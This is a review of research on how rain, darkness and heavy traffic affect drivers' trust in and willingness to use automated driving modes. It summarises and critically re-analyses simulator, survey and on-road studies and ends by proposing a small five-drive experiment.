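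Those figures are hard to reconcile. There were 152 drives in each kind of weather, and the individual scores had standard deviations of 0.81 and 0.70. If the drives are treated as independent, the difference of 0.34 is nearly four times its standard error of about 0.09. A gap that size would normally be clearly significant, and comparing the same people in both conditions should usually make it easier to detect. The same researchers found that alarms significantly affected trust, although the gap between drives with every alarm working and drives with none was no larger, at 0.33. The averages or the weather test may contain an error, so this experiment is poor evidence that rain leaves trust unchanged.

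Sheng and colleagues also found that pupils were wider in rain, at 4.05 millimetres against 3.82. Pupils widen under stress, so the rain may have made the students tense even if they did not say so. But pupils also widen when a picture is darker, as rainy scenes tend to be. The number of peaks in skin conductance, another common sign of stress, was slightly lower in rain. The body measurements therefore do not show that the students were more worried in the rain.

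### When the car gets worse along with the weather

Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) made the car drive worse in bad weather, as a real one might, which none of the experiments above did. Their online study, reported in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, involved 239 people in the United States. Participants watched a recording of a simulated Level 2 car driving through ten junctions, either in sunshine or in fog with snow. They rated their trust after each junction and could press the spacebar if they wanted to take over.

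At some junctions the car braked late and hard, starting less than 25 metres from the stop line instead of more than 60. The researchers counted these as unreliable junctions and gave the car more of them in bad weather:

| Junctions where the car braked smoothly | Sunshine | Fog and snow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Yes | No |
| 8 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 of 10 | No | Yes |

Nobody watched a faultless car in fog or a car with four faults in sunshine, so the overall averages could not show whether any drop in trust in fog was due to the fog or the late braking. They also could not show whether people forgive late braking more readily when they can see that conditions are bad.

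The middle row does allow a fair comparison, because the car made two mistakes in each kind of weather. In one pair of drives, the mistakes came at nearly the same points, the fifth and eighth junctions in sunshine and the fifth and ninth in fog. But Liu and colleagues wanted to predict how an individual's trust rises and falls, and they do not report a separate effect of visibility. In one of the fog and snow drives, participants' average trust began at about 77 out of 100 and rose until the car first braked late. Simulated bad weather did not stop people from trusting the car, though they may have trusted it more in sunshine.

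These people were only watching a video, but the sharp fall after late braking agrees with what Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found about reliability. In a real car, late braking or drifting in rain may damage trust more than the rain itself.

### Darkness

Darkness makes it much harder for drivers to see but doesn't make the road slippery. Mishler made driving harder for one of two groups of students by cutting the scene's general lighting to a quarter of its daytime level, with the car's headlights on. Both groups had to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to step in, as with Level 2 automation.

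Most of the seven drives lasted five or six minutes and went smoothly. On the fourth, a construction site blocked the lane. For a third of the students, the car steered around it. For another third, the car sounded a warning about six seconds beforehand for the driver to take over. For the rest, it drove straight at the site without warning.

Trust rose over the first three drives, fell after the failure or the takeover request, and had not fully recovered by the seventh drive. This happened both by day and by night (p = 0.47 for the overall difference in trust), and Mishler found no reliable evidence that a mistake reduced trust more in daylight. But the students did not find the night drives harder, so this was not a fair test of whether people forgive mistakes on difficult roads.

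The design made a difference between day and night hard to detect. Each student saw only one kind of lighting, so the night group had no daytime drives in the simulator for comparison. Mishler also told students to rate the system over all the drives so far, which measures something closer to general trust than to trust in the present situation. Dimming the scene also does not reproduce the tiredness of a late drive home, which may be one of the main reasons drivers want help at night.

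The crashes are a slight hint that the dark drives were harder than the students thought. When the car failed without warning, 10 of 21 students avoided the construction site by day and 6 of 21 at night. The effect of lighting on crashes was not significant, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. But a real difference would fit what researchers know about driving by hand. According to *Review of Driver Behavior Characteristics and Hazard Perception Enhancement in Low-Illumination Environments*, only a quarter of driving distance is covered at night, but nearly half of road deaths happen then. Alcohol and tiredness account for some of this. The review also describes drivers who underestimate their own speed in the dark, fail to slow down enough for what they can see, and scan less for hazards.

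If drivers do not notice how much worse they drive in the dark, they have little reason to want automation more at night, even where it would help them. In fog, by contrast, drivers can tell that they cannot see well. This might explain why Tomasevic and colleagues found a large effect of fog while Mishler found no effect of darkness, although they also studied different questions.

The review describes research on driver behaviour at night as significantly limited. The review deals mostly with manual driving, and the automation studies it covers concern hazard perception, stress and situation awareness. They don't show whether drivers would hand over control after dark. Anyone deciding about an automated mode for night driving should therefore treat the effect of darkness on acceptance as unknown, not as zero.

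### Drivers who use automation in bad weather

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed drivers of partially automated cars, some of whom reported using automation in bad weather on real roads. They treat this as a need that an automated car might meet, and place it under comfort and pleasure, not safety, in their ranking of what users want.

The ranking proposed by Nordhoff and colleagues offers one way to reconcile the interviews with the simulator results. In it, people look for comfort only once they feel safe and trust the car. Owners who have used a system for months may have reached that point, so in rain they notice mainly that it makes the drive less tiring. Most participants in the study by Tomasevic and colleagues were using the automation for the first time. Nordhoff and colleagues have not yet tested the ranking, but if it is right, rain should put off new users more than experienced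 ones, which researchers could check.

Drivers also give up less control with Level 2. They can brake as soon as they feel uneasy, so switching the system on in rain may feel like accepting some help rather than handing over the car. Owners of Level 2 cars chose to buy them, and may like automation more than most drivers do.

The interview and simulator findings may be consistent. A driver who uses automation on 80% of her dry trips and 40% of her wet ones can truthfully tell an interviewer that she uses it in the rain, although she is half as likely to use it then. The interview reports also do not establish that drivers switch automation on because of the rain. They may use it on every commute, including the wet ones.

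In a survey by Lehtonen and colleagues (2022), cited by Nordhoff and colleagues, people who travel in the dark expected to travel more with an automated car. This may be because they find night driving unpleasant, but they may also have long commutes or late shifts that make automation attractive at any hour. Since the question was about a car they might have one day, their answers measure acceptability.

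Records of when drivers switch automated mode on could show how much rain and darkness affect its use, provided they also cover manual driving. Suppose 5% of the distance that a group of cars covers in automated mode is in rain. If 5% of all their driving is also in rain, the rain has made no difference. If 10% of all their driving is in rain, drivers use automation a little less than half as much in rain as in dry weather. The calculation should exclude any stretch where the system could not have been switched on, because the driver had no choice there.

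## Heavy traffic and demanding roads

Drivers expect to use automation in a traffic jam about as readily as on an open motorway. In two simulator experiments, extra vehicles alone made no measurable difference to acceptance or use. City centres and fast traffic that keeps changing speed seem to put drivers off more. Much of the confusion about "heavy traffic" arises because the phrase covers at least four situations.

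### Four kinds of heavy traffic

In a slow, stop-and-start motorway queue, the driver has little to decide. All the traffic is moving the same way, and a collision would probably do more damage to vehicles than to people. The first certified Level 3 system, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, was designed for roughly this situation. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) reports that the system at first worked only on certain stretches of German motorway at up to 60 km/h. A version available in 2025 extended this to flowing traffic at up to 95 km/h.

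Dense, fast traffic moves at close to normal speed with small gaps between vehicles. Drivers merge and change lanes, and when one brakes sharply, those behind may have to brake too. If the automation makes a mistake here, the driver has perhaps a second or two to correct it, and a crash at that speed could be fatal.

Close following involves only one other vehicle and can happen on an almost empty road. At 90 km/h, a time headway of 1.5 seconds is a gap of about 38 metres.

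Traffic on a busy city street moves as slowly as a queue, but the car shares the street with pedestrians, cyclists, buses and delivery vans. They follow different rules, some follow none, and any of them may move into the car's path.

A driver could reasonably want automation in a traffic jam but refuse it on a busy city street. If researchers ask about "heavy traffic", the driver's answer will depend on which situation they imagine.

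### Where drivers expect to use automation

*Intention to use a fully automated car* (Payre and two colleagues, 2014) reports an online survey of 421 French drivers. Payre's doctoral thesis, *Conduite complètement automatisée* (2015), gives the fullest account. Respondents read about a car whose computer handled speed, distance from other vehicles, braking and manoeuvres while they remained responsible for it. They then estimated, for each of several situations, how much of the time they would use it.

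*Drivers' Intentions to Use Different Functionalities of Conditionally Automated Cars* (Louw, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 18,631 drivers in 17 countries for L3Pilot, a European research project on Level 3 cars. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they planned to use a particular automated function once it was available.

| Situation | Share of the time French drivers would use full automation | Intention to use a Level 3 function (1 to 5) |
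|---|---|---|
| Parking | 67% | 3.70 |
| Motorway | 62% | 3.44 |
| Traffic jam | 60% | 3.40 |
| City centre (France) or urban roads (L3Pilot) | 29% | 3.40 |

The French percentages are average shares of time, but *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality on Drivers' Automation* (Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg, 2023) quotes them as shares of drivers. An average of 60% in traffic jams does not mean that 60% of people would use automation there, or that a typical driver would use it 60% of the time. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, so many respondents must have been far from the average. Some would probably use automation in nearly every jam and others in hardly any.

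The two-point difference between motorways and jams is too small to show a preference, but the figure for city centres is less than half that for jams. In Payre's five interviews before the survey, all five drivers said they would not use automation in a city centre because it was too risky, especially with children crossing the road.

Payre suggests that automation appeals on motorways because they are monotonous and in jams because they are stressful. City driving is stressful too, so stress alone cannot explain why automation appeals less there. Payre also suggests that drivers may have more confidence in their own skills where hazards are frequent.

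Louw and colleagues found no such aversion to city driving. Intention to use was the same for the urban and traffic-jam functions, and only parking differed. The type of function accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Each question had more than 4,600 respondents, so the study would almost certainly have detected even a 0.1-point difference between jams and urban roads.

The surveys' designs may explain the disagreement. In France, each person judged all four situations and could compare them, and a city centre looks much riskier when compared with a motorway. Louw and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one function, so people who answered about urban roads had no motorway to compare them with. "Urban roads" also include quiet residential streets, whereas "city centre" suggests busy ones. Some drivers may also plan to use an urban function only when the streets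 are quiet.

The French study's question is closer to the decision about where to offer an automated mode, because drivers will move between these settings in a single trip. But the L3Pilot result is a reason not to assume that people will reject an urban mode altogether.

Neither survey covers driving at high speed on a crowded motorway. Louw and colleagues defined the motorway function as working at high speed without congestion, and the traffic-jam function as working at low to medium speed in dense traffic. A driver doing 100 km/h with little room on either side fits neither definition. Both surveys also measured only acceptability.

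### Adding traffic in a simulator

In *Explaining acceptance and acceptability of connected automated vehicles*, Post, Ünal and colleagues (2025) had 46 participants ride in a simulated automated car that could communicate with its surroundings, in traffic of low and high complexity. The experience made participants rate such cars as safer and more trustworthy. Traffic complexity had no effect on acceptance, perceived safety or trustworthiness, although the researchers had expected it to.

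The study's chance of detecting a moderate effect, usually defined as half a standard deviation, depends on how it compared the 46 participants' ratings. If each person rated the car after both kinds of traffic, and the two ratings correlated at 0.5, the chance was about 90%. With two separate groups of 23, it would have been below 40%. Even the stronger design would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a large effect of traffic complexity, but it does not rule out a small one.

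Post and colleagues also measured acceptance of the car as a whole, so a participant might have wanted a car like this for other trips even if she preferred to drive through the complex traffic herself.

Halin and colleagues recorded the behaviour of 29 people driving a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, which they could switch on or off at any time. Participants still had to steer, so they gave up less control than they would at Level 2 or 3. Every drive took place in clear daylight and followed the same route of about eight minutes, through a small town with traffic lights and then along a three-lane highway.

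Each participant drove the route six times, twice at each of three levels of complexity. On one of the two drives at each level, a voice asked them to add two-digit numbers, such as 83 and 42, to imitate a demanding conversation. After every drive, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that driving safely had been complicated.

| Complexity | Vehicles on the route | Roadworks | Time with cruise control on (undistracted / distracted) | Difficulty of driving safely (undistracted / distracted) |
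|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 37 | 0 | 52% / 53% | 2.6 / 3.4 |
| Medium | 80 | 0 | 50% / 50% | 3.3 / 3.9 |
| High | 80 | 3 | 43% / 42% | 3.4 / 4.9 |

Use fell by only about 2 percentage points when the number of vehicles more than doubled, a difference that could easily be chance. It fell by about 8 more when roadworks also closed one or two of the three lanes. Only the combined drop, from the low level to the high level, was statistically significant. The roadworks are the more likely cause, but with 29 drivers the experiment could not separate their effect from that of the extra vehicles.

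Drivers found the medium level harder than the low one but used cruise control just as much. Distraction made driving feel even harder, but it didn't change how much they used cruise control either. Some participants said they switched cruise control on during the sums to give themselves less to do. Participants found cruise control difficult to activate in complex traffic, especially while distracted. If some drivers wanted more help and others wanted more control, the two responses could have cancelled out in the average.

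The drop at roadworks may partly reflect an awkward design. Pressing the brake switches cruise control off in most cars, but in this simulator the pedal did nothing while cruise control was on, so drivers who wanted to slow down had to press a button first. The system did not adjust to speed limits either, so drivers had to lower the set speed themselves when the limit fell from 90 to 70 km/h at the roadworks. Both features made cruise control less attractive where drivers had to slow down often. Drivers switched it on between three and four times per drive, with no significant change, so they seem to have kept trying it but left it on for shorter periods.

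This experiment tested moving traffic and lane closures. Traffic never came to a standstill, and every drive had the same 30 pedestrians, so the results do not apply directly to queues or busier city streets.

### What drivers do and feel on real roads

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla on roads around Delft and Rotterdam. The car could control its speed and help with steering. Afterwards, participants were generally comfortable with the idea of using these functions on monotonous highways, congested highways and winding roads, but less comfortable with using them in unstable traffic and on roundabouts.

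Traffic engineers call traffic unstable when the road is so near its capacity that a small disturbance can turn steady flow into stop-and-go driving. Participants thus distinguished between two kinds of traffic that could look the same in a simple vehicle count. This finding is tentative because only 11 of the 30 participants met congestion during the experiment, and the rest had to rely on earlier experience or imagination. The researchers had also encouraged participants not to use the automation on roundabouts, where it was not designed to work.

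Every 40 seconds during the drive, participants also rated their trust in the situation as a whole and, when using automation, in the automation. Average trust in the situation was only slightly lower on a much busier highway with more lanes and several interchanges (82.1%) than on a quiet two-lane one (84.9%). Trust in the automation did not differ reliably between the roads. Participants nearly always drove the busy highway after the quiet one, so growing familiarity may have hidden part of the busy highway's effect.

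When the car controlled its speed, drivers kept a foot on or above the pedals about 77% of the time on the quiet highway but only 51% of the time in congestion. They may have been more willing to leave the braking to the car when traffic was slow, or they may just have become more comfortable as the trip went on, since the quiet highway came near the start.

The Dutch drivers seemed untroubled by close following, although it had made drivers in the simulator study by Tomasevic and colleagues less willing to engage automation. When driving manually on the busy Dutch highway, they came within 0.8 seconds of the vehicle ahead about 66 times an hour. They could squeeze a sensor under the thumb whenever they felt at risk, but across the whole experiment they did so in only about 3% of these close approaches. They may have felt at risk more often than this, because half of them said they sometimes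 forgot to press the sensor.

The drivers probably chose most of those short gaps themselves. A driver who is comfortable following closely may still object when an automated car does the same. Stapel and colleagues set the Corolla's automation to keep a 1.8-second gap, so they did not test how drivers would react to an automated car that followed as closely as the drivers themselves did. On the busy highway, the automation reduced gaps under 0.8 seconds to about 42 an hour.

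Halama and colleagues let drivers choose when to use automation, whereas participants in the Dutch study used it when the researchers told them to. They recruited 38 people who had never used Level 2 automation and had them drive a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which could control speed alone or speed and steering together. The 24-kilometre loop north of Berlin included motorway and rural road. During six intervals of about two minutes, three on each type of road, experimenters in the car noted whether the driver had handed over control at least once.

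Drivers used combined speed and steering control in 87 of 114 motorway intervals (76%) and 72 of 114 rural ones (63%). They used no automation in 5% of motorway intervals and 13% of rural ones. The odds ratio for using combined control on rural roads compared with motorways was about 0.53, a moderate reduction from a high motorway rate. A single handover was enough for an interval to count as use, so these figures do not measure how long drivers left the automation on.

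Some of the difference may come from the car, because Autopilot was available only when conditions allowed and rural roads have more of the faded lane markings that can stop it from working. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. For the difference in non-use, Halama and colleagues report a value of 86.81 from McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results. Autopilot went unused in 6 intervals on motorways and 15 on rural roads, and with those counts the test value cannot exceed 9. The counts still suggest somewhat less use on rural roads, and they deserve more weight than the reported tests.

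The participants were also unusually keen on technology, averaging 5.05 out of 6 on a scale measuring interest in it. Less enthusiastic drivers might avoid automation on rural roads more often. Halama and colleagues compared types of road without varying the amount of traffic, so their results cannot show how drivers respond to heavy motorway traffic.

In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, 71 first-time users drove cars with Level 2 automation on two interstate highways in Utah, then rated statements about their experience from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint. They were slightly uncomfortable handing over control in heavier traffic (3.28) and a little more so on curvy and hilly roads (3.48). The researchers describe this discomfort as restraint, but the ratings don't show that participants chose to use the automation less, because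 they had to keep it on except in rare cases such as debris on the road. Participants still agreed that they would use such systems as much as possible (3.68).

One of the two highways carries about 175,000 vehicles a day and the other about 19,000. The researchers found no significant differences between them in drivers' heart rate, heart-rate variability or reaction times, and combined the results. This is weak evidence that traffic hardly affected drivers, because traffic during a particular 20-minute drive may have differed from the daily average. The researchers say they did not examine traffic conditions.

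Logs of how often owners use automation at different traffic densities would be better evidence than the evidence above, but no one seems to have published them. Halin and colleagues cite a study by Gershon and colleagues of drivers switching between levels of automation in everyday use. Drivers often switched for reasons unrelated to any immediate risk, such as the system not behaving as they preferred. But the study did not relate the switches to how complex the traffic was.

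Manufacturers could fill this gap with data that many cars already produce. Adaptive cruise control sensors measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, and combining that distance with the car's speed would distinguish a traffic jam from a crowded but fast-moving road. As with rain, the analysis would have to exclude stretches where the system was unavailable.

### Predictability may matter more than the number of vehicles

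Drivers may care more about how well they can predict the vehicles around them than about how many there are. A hundred cars in a jam can do little except creep forward and stop, so they may be easier to predict than a single child on the pavement of a city street. Tomasevic and colleagues similarly suggested that uncertainty explains drivers' reluctance to use automation in fog.

The Dutch results fit this idea best. Participants were comfortable with automation in congestion but less so in unstable traffic. Being within 0.8 seconds of the vehicle ahead produced no measurable physical response, but being less than three seconds from a collision at the current closing speed produced the largest rise in skin conductance of any event the researchers studied. A short gap is predictable if it stays steady, but somebody has to act when it shrinks.

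The cruise-control experiment also fits the idea, though less firmly. Extra vehicles barely changed how much drivers used the system, but use dropped more at roadworks, where lanes end and people have to merge. The result from Post and colleagues is consistent with the idea if their complex traffic was busy but orderly, but counts against it if vehicles behaved unexpectedly. The L3Pilot survey counts against the idea, because people were as willing to use automation on urban roads as in jams.

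Low speed could also explain why drivers accept automation in queues, since little can go badly wrong, but then people should prefer automation in jams to automation on fast motorways, and neither survey found that they do. Tedium is a stronger alternative explanation. Jams and quiet motorways are boring as well as predictable, so drivers may want automation there simply because it spares them dull work. Halama and colleagues found some support for this. On rural roads, drivers' use of Autopilot was related to how useful they found it (a correlation of 0.47) but not clearly to how critical the handover seemed (−0.14). On motorways, use was related to both (0.30 and −0.32).

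Winding roads might help separate the two explanations, because bends are predictable but rarely boring, but the evidence conflicts. The Dutch drivers were comfortable using automation on a winding road with little traffic, while the Utah drivers were slightly uncomfortable using it on curvy and hilly roads. The researchers used different cars and asked different questions, so the conflict may have nothing to do with the roads.

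A simulator experiment could test the effect of predictability directly by combining light or heavy traffic with steady or erratic driving by other vehicles. If predictability matters more than the number of vehicles, drivers should be less willing to hand over control among a few erratic vehicles than among many steady ones. Asking drivers how bored they were would help rule out boredom as an explanation.

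If the idea is right, a driver on a crowded motorway may change her mind about using automation several times in one trip. She might let the car drive in a standing queue, want to take over when the queue breaks up and people start changing lanes, and let the car drive again once the traffic settles. She would be taking over just as driving became more demanding, and traffic density affects both how quickly and how well drivers take over.

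## Rain, darkness and traffic together

Drivers can face rain, darkness and heavy traffic at once, but most studies change only one condition at a time. No published experiment seems to have varied light, weather and traffic together and measured acceptance. The closest evidence comes from two French surveys that combined rain with traffic, one on preferred speed and the other on comfort.

### Three ways conditions can combine

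Suppose drivers rate their willingness to engage automation from 0 to 10, and the average on a clear, quiet day is 8. Rain alone lowers it by 3 points, heavy traffic by 2 and darkness by 1.

| Pattern | Willingness on a wet night in heavy traffic |
|---|---|
| Sum of the parts | 2 |
| More than the sum | Below 2 |
| Only the worst part | 5 |

Rain reduces grip, darkness hides the edge of the road, and heavy traffic leaves less room to correct a mistake. If drivers treat these as separate reasons to doubt automated driving, each should make them a little less willing to use it, regardless of the other two. The combined drop in acceptance should then equal the sum of the three separate drops.

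Fuller's task-capability model suggests that rain, darkness and heavy traffic together could reduce acceptance by more than the sum of their separate effects. A driver may cope easily with rain or traffic alone because she has ability to spare, but together they may require more ability than she has. The conditions also make each other worse. Lorries throw up spray, headlights glare on wet asphalt, and a gap that feels safe on a dry road may feel too short on a slippery one.

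If one good reason is enough for a driver to refuse automated driving, only the worst condition should affect acceptance. A driver who has decided not to trust the car because she can't see the road won't change her mind when traffic builds up. Heavy traffic may also offset some of the danger of rain by slowing everyone down.

The true pattern could lie between these, with a combined loss greater than the worst part but smaller than the sum.

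### How fast people want the car to go

Delmas and colleagues surveyed 103 French-speaking drivers online, recruiting them by email and through Facebook groups. Fifty-nine were women, the average age was 41, and about half of the drivers had used adaptive cruise control, lane centring or both.

Participants read short scenarios about Charlie, who was riding in a Level 3 car. Charlie was on a motorway, a secondary road or a town-centre street, in clear weather or heavy rain, with few or many vehicles around. The paper reports 24 scenarios, but these conditions make only 12 combinations.

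For each scenario, participants gave the speed they would want the car to drive if they were Charlie and the speed they would drive themselves, from 0 to 180 km/h. The researchers told them to assume nobody would be fined for speeding.

People wanted the automated car to slow down in rain and heavy traffic about as much as they did themselves. Rain lowered their own average speed from 86.6 to 75.4 km/h, and the speed they wanted from the car from 83.7 to 72.2 km/h. Heavy traffic lowered their own speed from 83.4 to 78.6 km/h, and the speed they wanted from the car from 80.5 to 75.4 km/h.

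Participants also wanted the automated vehicle to drive about 3 km/h slower than they would themselves, a statistically significant difference in all 12 combinations of conditions. The researchers had expected the two speeds to match to within 2.97 km/h, but could not show this for any combination. They chose that margin because their sample was large enough to test it, so it does not indicate what difference a passenger would notice.

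The gap between the speed participants would drive and the speed they wanted from the car depended on trust, which they rated from 1 to 5. The fitted line predicts that people with the lowest trust would want the car to go about 7.8 km/h slower than they would drive, and that those with the highest trust would want almost exactly their own speed. Trust explained about 15% of the variation in the gap.

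Delmas and colleagues report that road type interacted with rain and with traffic. They treated both interactions as exploratory and did not test them for significance.

| Road | Rain: drop in own speed | Rain: drop in car's speed | Heavy traffic: drop in own speed | Heavy traffic: drop in car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 21.2 km/h (17%) | 21.7 km/h (17%) | 6.2 km/h (5%) | 7.3 km/h (6%) |
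| Secondary road | 7.4 km/h (9%) | 7.7 km/h (10%) | 4.4 km/h (5%) | 4.5 km/h (6%) |
| Town centre | 5.0 km/h (10%) | 5.0 km/h (11%) | 3.7 km/h (8%) | 3.6 km/h (8%) |

A few cells in the published tables repeat wrong figures, so the car's average speed of 83.7 km/h in clear weather and its town-centre drop in heavy traffic come from the other figures in the paper.

The researchers conclude that rain and traffic both had their strongest effect on motorways, and suggest that people need to slow down more where speed itself makes driving demanding. Both effects were largest on motorways when measured in km/h, but as a percentage of speed, the effect of traffic was largest in town centres. Whether two conditions reinforce each other can therefore depend on the unit of measurement.

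French law may also explain much of the effect of rain on motorways. The law lowers the usual motorway limit from 130 to 110 km/h in wet weather, and participants' own average speed fell from 128 to 107 km/h. Telling people to ignore fines would not necessarily remove a habit they learned from the law.

Delmas and colleagues do not report the interaction between rain and traffic. However, they give a test result and a standard deviation for each of the 12 combinations, which is enough to work out the gap between the two speeds in each. These are the averages across the three types of road:

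| Condition | How much slower people wanted the car to go than they would drive |
|---|---|
| Clear, few vehicles | 2.6 km/h |
| Heavy rain, few vehicles | 3.2 km/h |
| Clear, many vehicles | 3.2 km/h |
| Heavy rain, many vehicles | 3.3 km/h |

If the effects of rain and traffic had added up, the last figure would be about 3.8. The result is closer to what would be expected if only the worst condition mattered, but the difference is only half a kilometre per hour. The results also varied between the three types of road. On secondary roads, the gap was smaller with rain and traffic together than with rain alone, so chance could easily explain the overall pattern.

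### Preferred speed is a weak substitute for acceptance

Every participant in the speed survey had to imagine that the car was already driving itself, with no option to refuse. Someone who would never use automation in heavy rain still had to name a speed, and might have given the same answer as someone happy to use it.

A lower preferred speed does not mean lower acceptance, because people also slow down when they drive themselves. The gap between the speed they want from the car and the speed they would drive is more informative, because it leaves out the caution common to both. Its link with trust suggests that it reflects some of their doubts about the car. But a driver who wants the car to go 5 km/h slower than they would drive may still be willing to use it at that speed.

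Participants only imagined the drive, so their answers also measure acceptability. The survey is therefore better evidence about how an automated car should adjust its speed than about whether people would switch it on.

### Comfort in rain and traffic

The survey in *Effects of environmental, vehicle and human factors on comfort* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2022) measured comfort, which is closer to acceptance. It used similar scenarios with a Level 3 car, but also varied whether the car drove at the speed limit or 20 km/h below it. The 201 participants rated how comfortable they would feel from 1 to 20, with comfort defined as a sense of wellbeing without unease.

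The doctoral thesis *Ma voiture automatisée devrait-elle conduire comme moi ?* (Delmas, 2023), which includes the survey, gives the average for each combination of rain, traffic and speed. The last two rows show the predictions of the sum and worst-part patterns for rain and traffic together.

| Condition | Comfort at the speed limit | Comfort at 20 km/h below |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, few vehicles | 13.97 | 11.99 |
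| Clear, many vehicles | 10.59 | 10.49 |
| Heavy rain, few vehicles | 9.03 | 9.78 |
| Heavy rain, many vehicles | 6.97 | 8.41 |
| *Prediction for both: sum of the parts* | 5.65 | 8.28 |
| *Prediction for both: only the worst part* | 9.03 | 9.78 |

At the speed limit, rain alone lowered acceptance by 4.9 points, traffic alone by 3.4, and the two together by 7.0, about 84% of the sum of their separate effects. When the car drove more slowly, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum. This dependence on speed was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

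The rating scale may explain some of the shortfall at the speed limit. A cluster analysis identified 46 participants who were uncomfortable in every condition. Their average rating in the worst condition was 2.04, and the lowest possible rating was 1, so they had little room to report feeling worse. Their answers would make the combined loss look smaller than the sum of the separate losses even if each added condition made them more uncomfortable.

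The combined effect of rain and road type was closer to the worst-part pattern. In clear weather, people expected to feel about a point less comfortable in town centres than on motorways (11.2 against 12.2). In heavy rain, the difference almost disappeared (8.5 against 8.6).

Neither survey found that rain and traffic together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. Written scenarios may be poorly suited to detecting this, though, because someone who reads that the weather is very rainy and that there are many vehicles can weigh the two facts separately. On a real road, spray from the vehicle ahead blocks the driver's view, and she can feel that the car needs longer to stop. Written scenarios mostly leave out these physical reasons to expect a greater combined effect.

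Neither survey included darkness, and comfort is not the same as willingness.

### Other studies that combine conditions

In *Driver compliance with automation reliability information regarding hazardous environmental circumstances*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2020) asked 199 participants to read 16 scenarios in which a driver switches off the automation in a partially automated car, and to rate how far they agreed with the choice. The scenarios combined sunshine or heavy rain, clear or blurred road markings, a straight or winding road, and an indicator light showing whether the automation was near its limits. All four influenced people's judgements. However, agreeing with a fictional driver's choice is easier than taking control oneself, and the study did not test the effects of traffic or darkness.

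Ebinger and colleagues observed people's choices in a simulator. Average trust fell from 5.72 out of 7 in the low-risk drive to 3.77 in the high-risk drive, and takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive. The share of time drivers spent looking at a video fell from 42% to 27%. These effects are large, but the high-risk drive changed several things besides the weather, so the results do not show how the different conditions combine.

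*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* tested both manual and automated driving in daylight and in darkness, but it measured how drivers noticed and responded to hazards. Haselberger and colleagues combined rain with oncoming trucks, but their aim was to compare driving styles.

### An illustration with rain, fog and a vehicle close ahead

In the simulator study by Tomasevic and colleagues, the odds ratios for willingness to engage automation were 0.246 in rain and fog and 0.439 with a vehicle close ahead. The two conditions never occurred together, so the calculation below is only an illustration.

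If 80% of drivers are willing to use automated driving on an open road, the odds are 4. Rain and fog reduce the odds to 4 × 0.246 = 0.98, which means 50% of drivers are willing. A vehicle close ahead reduces the odds from 4 to 4 × 0.439 = 1.76, or 64% of drivers.

If neither condition changes the other's odds ratio, both ratios apply and the odds are 4 × 0.246 × 0.439 = 0.43, a probability of 30%. If only the worse condition has an effect, the probability stays at 50%. If the conditions reinforce each other, it is lower than 30%. For example, an extra odds ratio of 0.5 for the combination would reduce it to 18%.

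If the conditions don't interact, their combined effect can be predicted by multiplying odds ratios or by adding the losses in percentage points. Adding the losses, 30 points for rain and fog and 16 for the vehicle ahead, leaves 34% of drivers willing. Multiplying the odds ratios gives nearly the same figure here, but researchers should say beforehand which method they are using to define "no interaction".

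The multiplied figure of 30% is also uncertain. It ranges from 19% to 45% across the 95% interval for rain and fog, before allowing for uncertainty about the other ratio. A close vehicle is not the same as dense traffic, and the calculation leaves out darkness.

The difference between 30% and 50% matters to a designer because it changes how many drivers take back control. Suppose 1,000 cars are on a motorway, 800 of them in automated mode, when they meet fog and heavy traffic. If drivers switch the mode off as soon as they become unwilling to use it, 300 take the wheel in the worst-part case, which leaves 50% of cars in automated mode, and 500 in the multiplied case, which leaves 30%. They all do so at about the same time, in conditions that make a takeover difficult.

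How the conditions combine also affects which improvements are worth making. A designer could have the car leave a long enough gap that the vehicle ahead no longer bothers anyone. If the odds ratios multiply, this raises willingness in rain and fog from 30% to 50%. If only the worst condition counts, the longer gap has no effect until the designer also deals with the rain and fog.

### What an average can hide

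Like the French survey's averages for traffic jams, a figure of 50% in fog could combine drivers who always use automation with drivers who never do. A better display or a slower speed might persuade undecided drivers but could have no effect on those who refuse outright.

Outright refusals also affect how conditions appear to combine. Suppose that 20 out of 100 drivers always refuse automation. Of the other 80, 30 refuse it in rain and fog, and 16 refuse it with a vehicle close ahead. If those 16 are all among the 30, then 50 drivers are still willing when both conditions occur, as if only the worse condition mattered. If they are 16 different people, only 34 are willing, as if the two effects added together. Each driver follows a simple personal rule in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the same people object to both conditions. Separate averages for rain and traffic do not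 show this overlap.

Comfort varied widely between participants in the comfort survey. The 46 who were always uncomfortable averaged 8.11 out of 20 even in their favourite conditions, a clear, quiet motorway at the speed limit. Another group of 51 never averaged below 12.47, even in heavy rain and traffic. Slowing the car raised overall comfort in heavy rain and traffic from 6.97 to 8.41, but across all conditions it had no significant effect on the 46. A designer who looked only at the overall improvement might assume that slowing the car had also made this group more comfortable.

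### The smallest useful experiment

Five short drives per person would be enough to distinguish the sum from the worst part:

1. A dry day with light traffic
2. The same drive in rain
3. The same drive in darkness
4. The same drive in heavy traffic
5. The same drive in rain, darkness and heavy traffic

Participants would begin each drive manually in a Level 3 car. Partway through, the car would offer to take over. Participants would accept or refuse, and rate from 0 to 10 how willing they were to let it drive. Researchers could use the choices to identify people who always refuse and the ratings to detect smaller changes in willingness. The car should drive equally well every time, and the order of the drives should vary.

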